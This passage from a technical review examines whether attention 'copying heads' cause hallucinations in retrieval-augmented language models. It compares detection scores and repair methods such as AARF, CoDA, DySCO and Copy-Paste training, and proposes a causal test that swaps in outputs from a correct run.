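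These results still support a broad version of the explanation, in which hallucination is associated with weak use of documents and strong use of memory. In all four models, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. But the method detected hallucinations about as well as *ReDeEP* or better without identifying any copying heads, so successful detection gives little reason to single out those heads.

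GPT-5 classified 50 hallucinations that the detector had missed, and 64% were summaries with low overall scores. In a similar but smaller check, the researchers found that most of the text in such summaries was faithful, so the average hid the contradiction. *ReDeEP*'s averages can hide contradictions in the same way.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both scores with measures of semantic entropy, the uncertainty about an answer's meaning regardless of its wording. If half of a model's sampled answers give 1,935.3 grams and half give 1,731, semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they all give 1,935.3 in different words, it is zero. A trained probe estimates semantic entropy from a single internal vector, so the model doesn't need to generate many answers.

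The new external score compares the estimate at the current token with the estimates at the document tokens that a head attends to most. The new internal score is how much a feed-forward layer changes the estimate. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than that of *ReDeEP*. The heads still determine which document tokens are compared, but the score now measures uncertainty, which can have many causes other than failed copying.

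### Does the pattern appear in a different model family?

Most of the evidence so far comes from Llama models. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated chunk-level ECS and PKS for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from another family. The model answered questions about the financial reports of large American companies. A trained detector and two language models labelled the answers, and the researchers kept 1,852 answers on which at least one of the language models agreed with the detector.

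Much of the original relationship between the scores and hallucination reappeared with a different model, a different domain and automatic labels. ECS was higher in truthful answers for all 448 heads. PKS was higher in hallucinated answers in nearly every layer, and the differences were largest in the later layers, except the last one.

The link to copying heads did not reappear in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues found no correlation between a head's copying score and how strongly its ECS was related to hallucination, so they started with all the heads and used a statistical procedure to remove redundant ones.

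This is the most direct evidence against extending the claim about copying heads to other models, but it has limits. Tan and colleagues used a different copying score, a substitute that takes less compute than one based on the full OV table. They also used the chunk version of ECS, which gives the same score to all heads that select the same sentence. This leaves less variation between heads for a copying score to explain. A very small model may also be organised differently from one with 7 billion parameters.

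Their detector found 90% of the hallucinated answers, but 36% of the answers it flagged were correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 84 when asked to check the same answers. Qwen3-0.6B itself scored only 32, so its internal scores contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. An F1 of 75 is still only moderate, because a detector that flagged every answer would score 67 if half of them were hallucinated.

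### Detecting errors that another model made

Tan and colleagues also used scores from Qwen3-0.6B to check answers by GPT-4.1 mini, a larger model from OpenAI. They ran Qwen3-0.6B on the documents and the finished answer, then calculated ECS and PKS from its activity. The F1 score was again 75, close to GPT-5's 77.

*LUMINA* found something similar with its own scores. Scores from Llama-2-7B were at least as good as those from Llama-3-8B on answers that Llama-3-8B itself had written. Scores from Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 4, both from 2025, also worked well on answers by older models, including GPT-4.

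This lets developers check answers from a model whose internal activity they cannot see. But it also makes detection weaker evidence of what caused an error. When Qwen3-0.6B processes an answer by GPT-4.1 mini, its copying heads cannot have caused the answer's mistakes. If its scores still identify those mistakes, they must reflect some relationship between the answer and the document. The answer might discuss something that the document doesn't mention, or its wording might be improbable according to Qwen3-0.6B.

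Different models may tend to fail in the same places, so that a passage which is hard for one model to copy is also hard for another, but these studies don't test this. If failures inside the model that wrote an answer leave a distinctive trace, its own scores should work better than another model's on the same answers. The result for Llama-3-8B shows no sign of this advantage, although it comes from LUMINA's scores and not from ECS and PKS.

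These studies of detection cover a narrow range of models by current standards. The largest model whose own activity researchers compared with its own errors is Llama-2-13B, from 2023. The newer Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 only read other models' answers. None of the studies reports separate results for answers given after a long written chain of reasoning. A model that reasons this way may copy a figure into its reasoning, then copy it again into the answer. This gives it another source for the figure, but also another step at which it can lose the figure.

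### False citations in long reports

Dassen and colleagues applied the scores to a different kind of error, false citations in reports written by their two Llama models. Each citation had the form "[Source: 1]". The detector used the model's activity at the digit to predict whether the cited document supported the statement. The statement could be true even if the citation was false.

Dassen and colleagues object that ECS covers the whole prompt, including instructions and the user's question, and that PKS relies on the logit lens, which can misrepresent intermediate layers. As printed by Sun and colleagues, the formula for ECS covers only the retrieved text, so the first objection may apply to an implementation and not to the definition. Their own framework, FACTUM, uses four scores:

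- Contextual alignment resembles ECS, but it weights every document token by the attention it receives instead of averaging the top 10%.
- Attention sink usage is the share of a head's attention on the first token of the input.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream.
- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between what the attention heads of a layer add and what its feed-forward part adds.

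The researchers trained three types of classifier on these scores and on ECS with PKS. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three. Perplexity needs no classifier, so it has a single value.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECS and PKS | 0.59–0.67 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Contextual alignment and parametric force | 0.65–0.68 | 0.59–0.69 |
| All four FACTUM scores | 0.68–0.72 | 0.69–0.74 |

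In the 8B model, ECS and PKS were only slightly better than guessing with two of the three classifiers, and worse than perplexity with all three. The scores clearly failed in this new setting, but Dassen and colleagues did not test the original detector with its selected heads. They first kept the heads and layers that correlated best with the labels, then combined the heads within each layer and reduced each score to a single feature. This could remove any contribution from a few copying heads.

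ECS may also be a poor measure for this task. A model's last-layer vector at the citation digit mainly serves to predict the next token, which is normally a closing bracket, so there is little reason for it to resemble the evidence in the document, even if the citation is correct. Contextual alignment uses the same vector. In the 8B model, it was higher for correct citations with one classifier, lower with another, and not significantly different with the third.

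The results for feed-forward layers contradict *ReDeEP* more directly. Parametric force was higher for correct citations in both models and with all three classifiers, whereas Sun and colleagues found higher PKS in hallucinated answers. Dassen and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers can help by confirming the retrieved information from memory.

However, parametric force is the size of a layer's output, while PKS is the change in the predicted token. A layer that adds a long vector but hardly affects the ranking of tokens has high parametric force and a PKS close to zero. A short vector can greatly affect the prediction when "9" and "7" are almost tied. The feature that represents parametric force may also be a trend across layers instead of an average, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean every feed-forward layer adds more.

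Memory also plays a different role in citation. A model may have memorised a wrong weight for the lunar samples, but it cannot have memorised that the document with the right weight is number 1 in the current prompt, so the feed-forward layers have no stored citation to promote. Strong feed-forward activity could therefore accompany correct citations even if memorised facts sometimes displace retrieved ones. But the two occurring together does contradict the more general assumption that strong feed-forward activity is a warning sign in any answer based on documents.

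The 8B model had only 107 false citations, so each of the ten test rounds had about 11. If every citation were independent, the standard error of an AUC of 0.70 would be about 0.03. The true error is probably larger, because citations from the same report are not independent. FACTUM's lead over ECS and PKS is larger than 0.03, but its lead of 0.02 to 0.07 over perplexity is less certain.

Llama-3.1-70B produced the labels, and two people checked 100 of them. Agreement corrected for chance (where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.68 between the model and each person, and was 0.71 between the two people. The labels are therefore about as consistent as human ones, but there are so few false citations that a few dozen different judgments could noticeably change the results.

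## Does strengthening copying heads make answers follow the retrieved text?

If copying heads add too little to the logit of the document's "9", multiplying their output should help the model write 1,935.3 grams instead of 1,731. The same change could also help if these heads worked normally and other components added too much to the logit of "7", so it can correct the answer without correcting the fault that caused the error.

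### AARF

The repair that Sun and colleagues propose is called AARF, for "Add Attention Reduce FFN". It changes the computation while the model writes and needs no retraining. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The *ReDeEP* detector calculates the token's hallucination score from ECS and PKS.
2. If the score is at or below a threshold, the model continues as usual.
3. If the score is above the threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the selected copying heads by a number greater than 1 and the output of the selected feed-forward layers by a number between 0 and 1.
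4. The model computes its logits from the altered outputs and writes the token.

On RAGTruth, the multipliers were 5 for the heads and 0.2 for the feed-forward layers, and the threshold was 0.4 for the two Llama-2 models and 0 for Llama-3-8B. On Dolly, the multipliers were 2 and 0.5, and the threshold was 0.6. Sun and colleagues presumably rescaled the scores before applying the threshold, because they had to multiply PKS by 100,000 to plot it, and values that small could never raise a token's score above 0.4.

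Suppose a copying head adds 1 point to the score for "9", the late feed-forward layers add 3 points to the score for "7", and the rest of the model adds equally to both. The model outputs "7". With the RAGTruth settings, the head adds 5 points and the feed-forward layers add 0.6, so the model outputs "9". Either change alone would have been enough, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.6. With the Dolly settings, the head adds 2 points and the feed-forward layers add 1.5, so the model outputs "9" only with both changes.

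Sun and colleagues tested the two changes only in combination, so their result doesn't show how much the copying heads contributed. The feed-forward layers may have contributed more. AARF scores tokens with the token version of the detector, and its formulas use the same symbols as the detector's for the selected heads and layers. If the selections are also the same, AARF would strengthen one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth and weaken ten of the 32 feed-forward layers. In Llama-3-8B, it would strengthen three heads and cut the output of 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers to a fifth of normal.

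Sun and colleagues evaluated AARF by having GPT-4o choose the more truthful answer from pairs written with and without it. They report the wins in a chart and conclude that AARF can reduce hallucinations "to a certain extent". The judge's prompt labels the answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and lists AARF first, which could bias the choice. It also discourages ties, so small or random differences count as wins. An answer with two errors can beat one with three, and a short answer can win by leaving out most of what the user asked for. Sun and colleagues don't report how AARF affected fluency or completeness.

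### Amplifying the document in many heads

Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of retrieved content to weakening attention to the evidence, and they want more heads to behave like copying heads. Their method, CoDA, amplifies the value vectors of context tokens that match the evidence. A value vector is x(j) · W_V, the part of a token's representation that a head carries to the current position. If a head puts a weight of 0.10 on the document's "9" and CoDA makes that token's value vector four times as large, the head's output changes as if the weight were 0.40. The other tokens keep their weights, which would shrink if CoDA increased the attention to the "9" instead.

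Shi and colleagues report that CoDA made answers more faithful and reduced hallucinations in their three Llama models. They also report that it remained effective with long and noisy contexts and added only a modest, stable amount of computation.

Amplification can also strengthen heads that suppress the document's content. Suppose a copying head adds 4 points to "9" and a suppressing head subtracts 1.5. If both read an amplified value vector and their outputs double, their total contribution rises from 2.5 to 5. But if the copying head adds only 2 and the suppressing head subtracts 3, doubling lowers the total from −1 to −2. Ortu and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where stronger attention to "Google" in two suppressing heads moved the model towards "Apple". CoDA's success therefore suggests that, on balance, the heads it changes promote the document's content. This isn't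 evidence that the usual copying heads had failed, because the added support also comes from many other heads.

### Using retrieval heads as a guide

*DySCO*, published in February 2026, also changes attention in every head, but it uses a few retrieval heads to decide which tokens matter. The method takes its heads from an existing list, which ranks them by their attention from a question to the relevant document. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, it used 16 heads. For every token the model writes, DySCO goes through three stages:

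1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, where most of these heads are, and averages their attention to each earlier token. This gives a relevance score r. To steady the scores, it combines them with those from the previous step, as 0.4 · r(previous) + 0.6 · r(new).
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of the total relevance, up to 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds ln β to the attention scores of the selected tokens in all heads, where β is greater than 1. Then it runs the whole model and writes the next token.

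Adding ln β before the softmax multiplies a token's share by β before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If the selected tokens had a total weight of w in some head, their new weight is

w′ = βw / (βw + 1 − w)

In the earlier example of a long answer, the weight on the document's "9" fell from 0.33 to 0.10. If DySCO selected only that "9" and β were 4, the weight would rise to 0.31. In practice, DySCO selects many tokens and leaves their weights relative to each other unchanged. In the ultrasound example, it would probably select both ranges of weeks, and a head that gave more weight to the wrong one would still do so.

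The researchers developed the method after studying an artificial task in which a model follows a path through a long list of connections. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, which would be the top 50 in a list of 1,000, but the attention they gave it dropped sharply. The heads thus seem to have found roughly the right place while their signal became diluted.

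The researchers tested DySCO on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Llama-3.1-8B. With inputs of 128,000 tokens and written reasoning, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 percentage points on LongBench v2, which asks questions about long real-world texts, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, which asks whether claims about a book are true. Qwen3-8B also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose DySCO's settings. When Llama-3.1-8B answered without written reasoning, DySCO raised its score from 46 to 52 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document.

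A control experiment with Qwen3-8B tested how much the choice of heads matters:

| Version | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path task, 16,000 tokens | Multiple-choice questions on books, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO with retrieval heads | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| DySCO with a fixed selection of tokens | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

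Random heads brought almost no improvement on the path task but nearly half of the copying heads' improvement on LongBench v2, so some of the benefit on LongBench v2 came from a rougher concentration of attention. Selecting the tokens only once, before the answer began, also worked less well, presumably because the relevant passage changes as the model reasons.

The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token, which slows generation. But processing a long input takes far more computation than generating a short answer, so the total computation for generating 8,000 tokens from a 128,000-token input rises by only 4% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). The researchers recommend DySCO for long inputs and suggest switching it off for short ones.

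These results suggest that, in long inputs, useful information from retrieval heads has too little influence on the rest of the model. They don't show that the retrieval heads' own output failed, because DySCO changes attention in all heads.

More attention to a document can also leave less for other parts of the input. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) found this in models that answer questions about images. Retrieved text reduced attention to the image and shifted the remaining image attention away from the relevant region, even when the text was informative. This happened without any repair method, and a repair that gives text still more attention could make it worse.

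### Teaching models to quote

Other researchers have made answers more faithful without targeting copying heads. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to prefer answers that reuse the wording of the document. They started from a pattern in RAGTruth's question-answering data, where models that copied more text hallucinated less. To measure copying, they used two quantities:

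κ = (1 / |A|) · Σ |f|

δ = (1 / |A|) · Σ |f|²

|A| is the number of tokens in the answer, and |f| is the length of a copied fragment. If a ten-token answer contains copied fragments of four and two tokens, κ is 0.6 and δ is 2. With a single copied fragment of six tokens, κ is still 0.6 but δ rises to 3.6, because δ gives more weight to longer fragments. The pattern comes from only six models, and the better models may have been better at both quoting and avoiding errors.

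To build the training data, the researchers prompted models to write several answers to each question, some ordinary and some made up largely of copied sentences. Automatic tests removed answers that were unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and another model ranked the rest. The researchers then added the correct final answer to the best high-copying version and wrong final answers to the others, which gave them about five pairs of preferred and rejected answers per question. They trained on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

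The table compares the result for Llama-3-8B with the results of two other methods. One only changes the prompt. The other, ParamMute (2025), suppresses feed-forward layers that its developers consider critical for stored knowledge. In all four tests, the documents contain false statements, and an answer counts as correct if it follows those statements.

| Method | Training examples | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several steps | ConFiQA, several conflicts |
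|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 67.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Copy-Paste | 365 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

The FaithEval result probably overstates the benefit of Copy-Paste, because 241 of the model's 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues tested the model on the remaining questions, but it had already trained on others of the same kind. None of the training questions came from ConFiQA, so the gains there are better evidence that the training generalises.

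ParamMute's results on ConFiQA fit the view that memorised knowledge outweighs the document. If a model writes the document's answer once its feed-forward layers are weakened, its attention heads must have supplied enough information to produce that answer. The heads may still have supplied less than usual, and weakening the feed-forward layers may have made up for it. Long and colleagues class ParamMute as a fine-tuning method, so weakening those layers may not account for all of its improvement.

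To see what their training changed, Long and colleagues compared each model's most likely tokens at each step with and without the document. They classed likely tokens that appear in the document as contextual knowledge, and tokens that were likely without the document as parametric knowledge. After training, contextual tokens scored higher and their scores peaked earlier in the answer, while parametric tokens scored lower. The model's internal vectors hardly changed for contextual tokens but changed considerably for parametric ones. Long and colleagues infer that training mainly reduced the model's confidence in its memory and did not improve its processing of the document.

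That inference relies on two-dimensional projections of vectors with thousands of numbers, and such projections can hide differences. The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation based on induction heads, but they didn't measure any heads. Quoting could help induction heads find the right figure. If the model has learned to write "brought back", as the document does, instead of "collected", an induction head can match those words and find the figure that follows them. Training could therefore make copying more reliable by changing the words the model writes before the figure, even if the copying heads don't change.

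*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* intervenes even later, using attention and uncertainty to guide the choice of the next token. *CoRect* (2026) looks for layers that cause conflicts and corrects the running vector there. Without being given the right answer, it found more than 70% of the layers that an established method identifies as critical. Faithfulness seems to improve after changes at many points in the computation, so it is hard to infer where a fault is from where a repair works.

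### Fluency, summaries and reasoning

Strict copying can produce awkward text. Before training any models, Long and colleagues compared several ways of prompting for answers that copy heavily from the document. The table shows averages over three datasets. Faithfulness combines two automatic measures of how well the document supports an answer. They measured fluency with GPT-2's perplexity, where lower values suggest more fluent writing.

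| Prompt | Mistral-7B: faithfulness | Mistral-7B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 60.5 | 18.8 | 77.4 | 25.2 |
| Copied sentences only | 87.7 | 47.3 | 91.4 | 29.2 |
| Copied sentences with linking phrases | 89.3 | 52.8 | 82.0 | 20.5 |
| Draft revised to copy more | 87.3 | 21.0 | 88.7 | 21.1 |

Mistral-7B wrote much less fluently when it had to use complete sentences from the document, but repeated revision avoided most of this loss of fluency. Copying raises faithfulness scores almost by definition, since a document always supports its own sentences. A quoted sentence can be faithful and still not answer the question, so the researchers measured relevance separately. Revised drafts were the most relevant of the three high-copying versions.

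Changing a model's internal activity can cause similar problems. Zhao, Gao and colleagues note in *Resonant Context Anchoring* that suppressing neurons or comparing several predictions often makes text less fluent or generation slower. The limited evidence on summaries is favourable. *CoRect* reports gains in both question answering and summarising, with no loss of fluency.

The available results on reasoning are also mostly positive. Besides DySCO's gains, Copy-Paste training raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 94.4% on the harder ConFiQA questions, which require several steps or involve several facts, when the supplied documents were true. These tests always supplied a document, so they don't measure whether the model became worse at answering from memory.

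### When the document is wrong

A repair that makes a model copy more will also make it copy more errors. If a document misprints the weight of the lunar samples as 1,835.3 grams and the model has learned the right figure, a stronger copying head promotes the wrong digit. AARF may be especially likely to intervene in this case, because its score rises when the answer departs from the document and late layers change the prediction, and both are likely when a model correctly overrides a false statement. Sun and colleagues could not have detected this problem in their evaluation because all their documents were accurate.

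*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) measured how much harm wrong documents do. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were correct, meaning true regardless of what the document states. The last column is for a version that the researchers trained to keep its own answer when the document is misleading.

| Document | Original model, no document | Original model, with document | Trained model, with document |
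|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one fact | 32 | 74 | 81 |
| Wrong, one fact | 32 | 11 | 29 |
| Wrong, several steps | 26 | 13 | 44 |
| Irrelevant, pharmacy exam | 64 | 62 | 68 |

Wrong documents reduced accuracy far more than irrelevant ones did. When given a wrong document, the original model correctly answered only 28.5% of the single-fact questions it had answered correctly without any document.

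One can estimate from these figures when always copying the document's answer would improve accuracy. A model that did this would be right only when the document was right. Compared with the original model on single-fact questions, it would gain 26 points on correct documents and lose 11 on wrong ones, so it would do better overall unless more than about 70% of the documents were wrong. On questions the original model can answer from memory, it would gain only 6 points and lose 28.5, so it would do worse overall once more than about 17% of the documents were wrong. Stronger copying is therefore most useful for facts the model doesn't know, such as recent ones.

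The benchmark scores of these methods can mislead readers who don't know which answers counted as correct. Long and colleagues also used ConFiQA's false documents, but they counted an answer as correct if it repeated the false statement. The answers behind Copy-Paste's 83.6% on single-fact questions would get no credit if repeating the false statement counted as an error. GPT-4o's reported score of 47.5% on FaithEval doesn't mean it is a worse model than the trained Llama-3-8B, since some of the answers marked wrong may have rejected a false statement.

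The training in the 2025 study reduced the harm from wrong documents without teaching the model to ignore correct ones. It rewarded correct answers both with and without documents, and encouraged the model to keep a correct remembered answer when a document was misleading. Accuracy was still slightly lower in some cases, such as multi-step questions with correct documents, where the model scored 75% and a version trained only to answer with documents scored 78%. Neither this study nor the Copy-Paste experiments tested AARF, CoDA or DySCO on wrong documents. CoDA's reported robustness to noisy contexts doesn't show that it would resist wrong documents, because a plausible false figure is harder to reject than an unrelated paragraph.

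### How to test what caused the error

None of these repairs shows that copying heads caused the original errors. Even testing AARF's head multiplier alone would not show this, because a large enough boost can outweigh almost any other influence on the answer. A better test would restore a head's normal output instead of amplifying it.

The table shows why, using two invented causes of the same error. In a correct run, the copying head adds 4 points to "9" and the feed-forward layers add 3 to "7". In one failure, the head adds only 1 point to "9". In the other, the head still adds 4, but the feed-forward layers add 6 to "7". The table gives the lead of "9" over "7" after each change.

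| Change to the failed run | Copying head too weak | Feed-forward layers too strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Head's output multiplied by 5 | +2 | +14 |
| Feed-forward output multiplied by 0.2 | +0.4 | +2.8 |
| Both, as in AARF | +4.4 | +18.8 |
| Head's output replaced with that of a correct run | +1 | −2 |
| Feed-forward output replaced with that of a correct run | −2 | +1 |

Every multiplication corrects both errors, so its success cannot distinguish between them. Only the replacements do.

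This experiment needs pairs of runs that differ as little as possible. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question can greatly change how often a model answers from memory. Researchers could therefore look for two wordings of the question about the lunar samples, one that the model answers with 1,935.3 and one that it answers with 1,731. If the question comes after the document, the vectors at the document's digits are identical in both runs, so any difference must arise in how information moves from the document to later positions or in what other components add.

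The researchers would replace the copying heads' output in the failed run with their output from the correct run at the final "1", where the two answers diverge. As a control, they would do the same with other heads from the same layers whose outputs are of similar size. If the error passes through the copying heads, restoring their output should correct more errors than restoring the control heads' output. Moving their output from the failed run into the correct one should also make the model write "7". An earlier component might still have started the problem, for example by giving the heads a poor query. In that case, restoring only the heads' attention weights should bring back the "9".

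They should also let the model finish its answer and check it against the document, since a better score for one digit doesn't guarantee a better sentence. With several hundred errors, they could estimate how many come from weak copying and how many from strong opposition. Questions with a single figure would be easiest to start with, because two correct versions of a long summary may use different words from the first sentence on, which makes it hard to know which outputs to exchange.
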